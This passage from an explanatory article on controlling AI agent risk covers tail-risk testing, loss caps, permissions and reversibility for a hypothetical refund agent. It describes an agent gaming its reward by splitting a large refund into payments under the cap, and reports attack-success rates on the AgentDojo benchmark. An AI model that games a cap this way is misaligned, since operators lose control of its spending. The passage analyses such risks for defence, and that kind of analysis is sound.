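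In a first attempt on toxic prompts, the penalty for changing the model applied to the wrong part of its output, and training destroyed the model's ability to give normal replies. Ordinary risk-reducing training with the same misplaced penalty did the same damage. With the penalty on the right part of the output, the minimal-change models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

The new passwords and prompts in these tests were of the same kinds as those in training, so the evidence is limited to familiar kinds of failure. If the training requests were all in dollars, the forecast could still miss a version of B that fails only on foreign currencies. A developer who had requests in foreign currencies could find and fix the fault directly. According to the paper, the method should be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small tests, but training against a risk score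 can make the score a worse measure of safety.

### Capping what an agent can lose

Permissions, spending caps and reversible actions limit the damage an agent can do, as does the rule that sends refunds above 500 dollars to staff, and none of them requires an estimate of the tail. If no run can lose more than c dollars, then the average loss, the expected shortfall at any level and the largest loss are all at most c. This is true of every version of the agent, so choosing a version that scored well by luck does far less harm. With a working cap of 500 dollars, a version of B that scored 4 dollars in a short test would have a true expected shortfall of at most 500 dollars.

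A cap on the loss from each failure also makes ordinary testing more informative. If 30,000 clean runs put the rate of costly failures below 1 in 10,000, and each failure can cost at most 500 dollars, these failures add less than 5 cents to the average loss per run. Without a cap, the same test sets no limit on the average loss, because one failure could cost any amount.

The retailer also needs a cap on the daily total, because losses of 500 dollars per refund can add up to as much as 5 million dollars a day. If genuine refunds average 40 dollars, the retailer pays out about 400,000 dollars on a normal day, so it could stop all payments at 500,000. With a much lower cap, it would have to refuse customers who are owed money.

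Training can also teach an agent to get around a cap. An agent rewarded for each completed request might learn to split a 2,000-dollar refund into four payments of 500. The payment system should therefore add up payments by customer and by day, and the agent should have no way to change the limits. Such a cap resembles the risk budget in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, except that it counts dollars paid out instead of points from a scorer.

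Some harms have no price that a payment system can count. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* distinguishes changes that an operator can undo at some cost from those that nobody can undo. For the first kind, the retailer can hold refunds for a day or keep deleted records for a month. For the second, it can restrict access, so that an agent able to open only the record of the customer it is serving could leak that record but not the whole database.

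Permissions protect only against actions that they forbid. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* includes Progent, a system that restricts an agent to the tool calls it needs, in its AgentDojo comparison. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced successful attacks only from 47.5 to 46.5 percent. Developers of a competing system ran this test, and the result depends on how they wrote the permissions. Progent probably stopped so few attacks because many of them used tools that the genuine tasks also needed. A refund agent must be able to pay refunds, so restricting it to the payment tool gives little protection without a limit on the amount.

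The people who set a cap also face pressure to raise it. If 200 genuine refunds a day exceed 500 dollars and each costs 10 dollars to check, the cap costs the retailer 2,000 dollars a day, and every check may count against the agent's pass rate. After a few months without a large loss, a manager may want to raise the limit to 50,000 dollars. The absence of large losses is no evidence that B handles large refunds safely, because the cap would have prevented such losses anyway. The staff's record of the payments B tried to make is much better evidence, if they examined each one before approving it.
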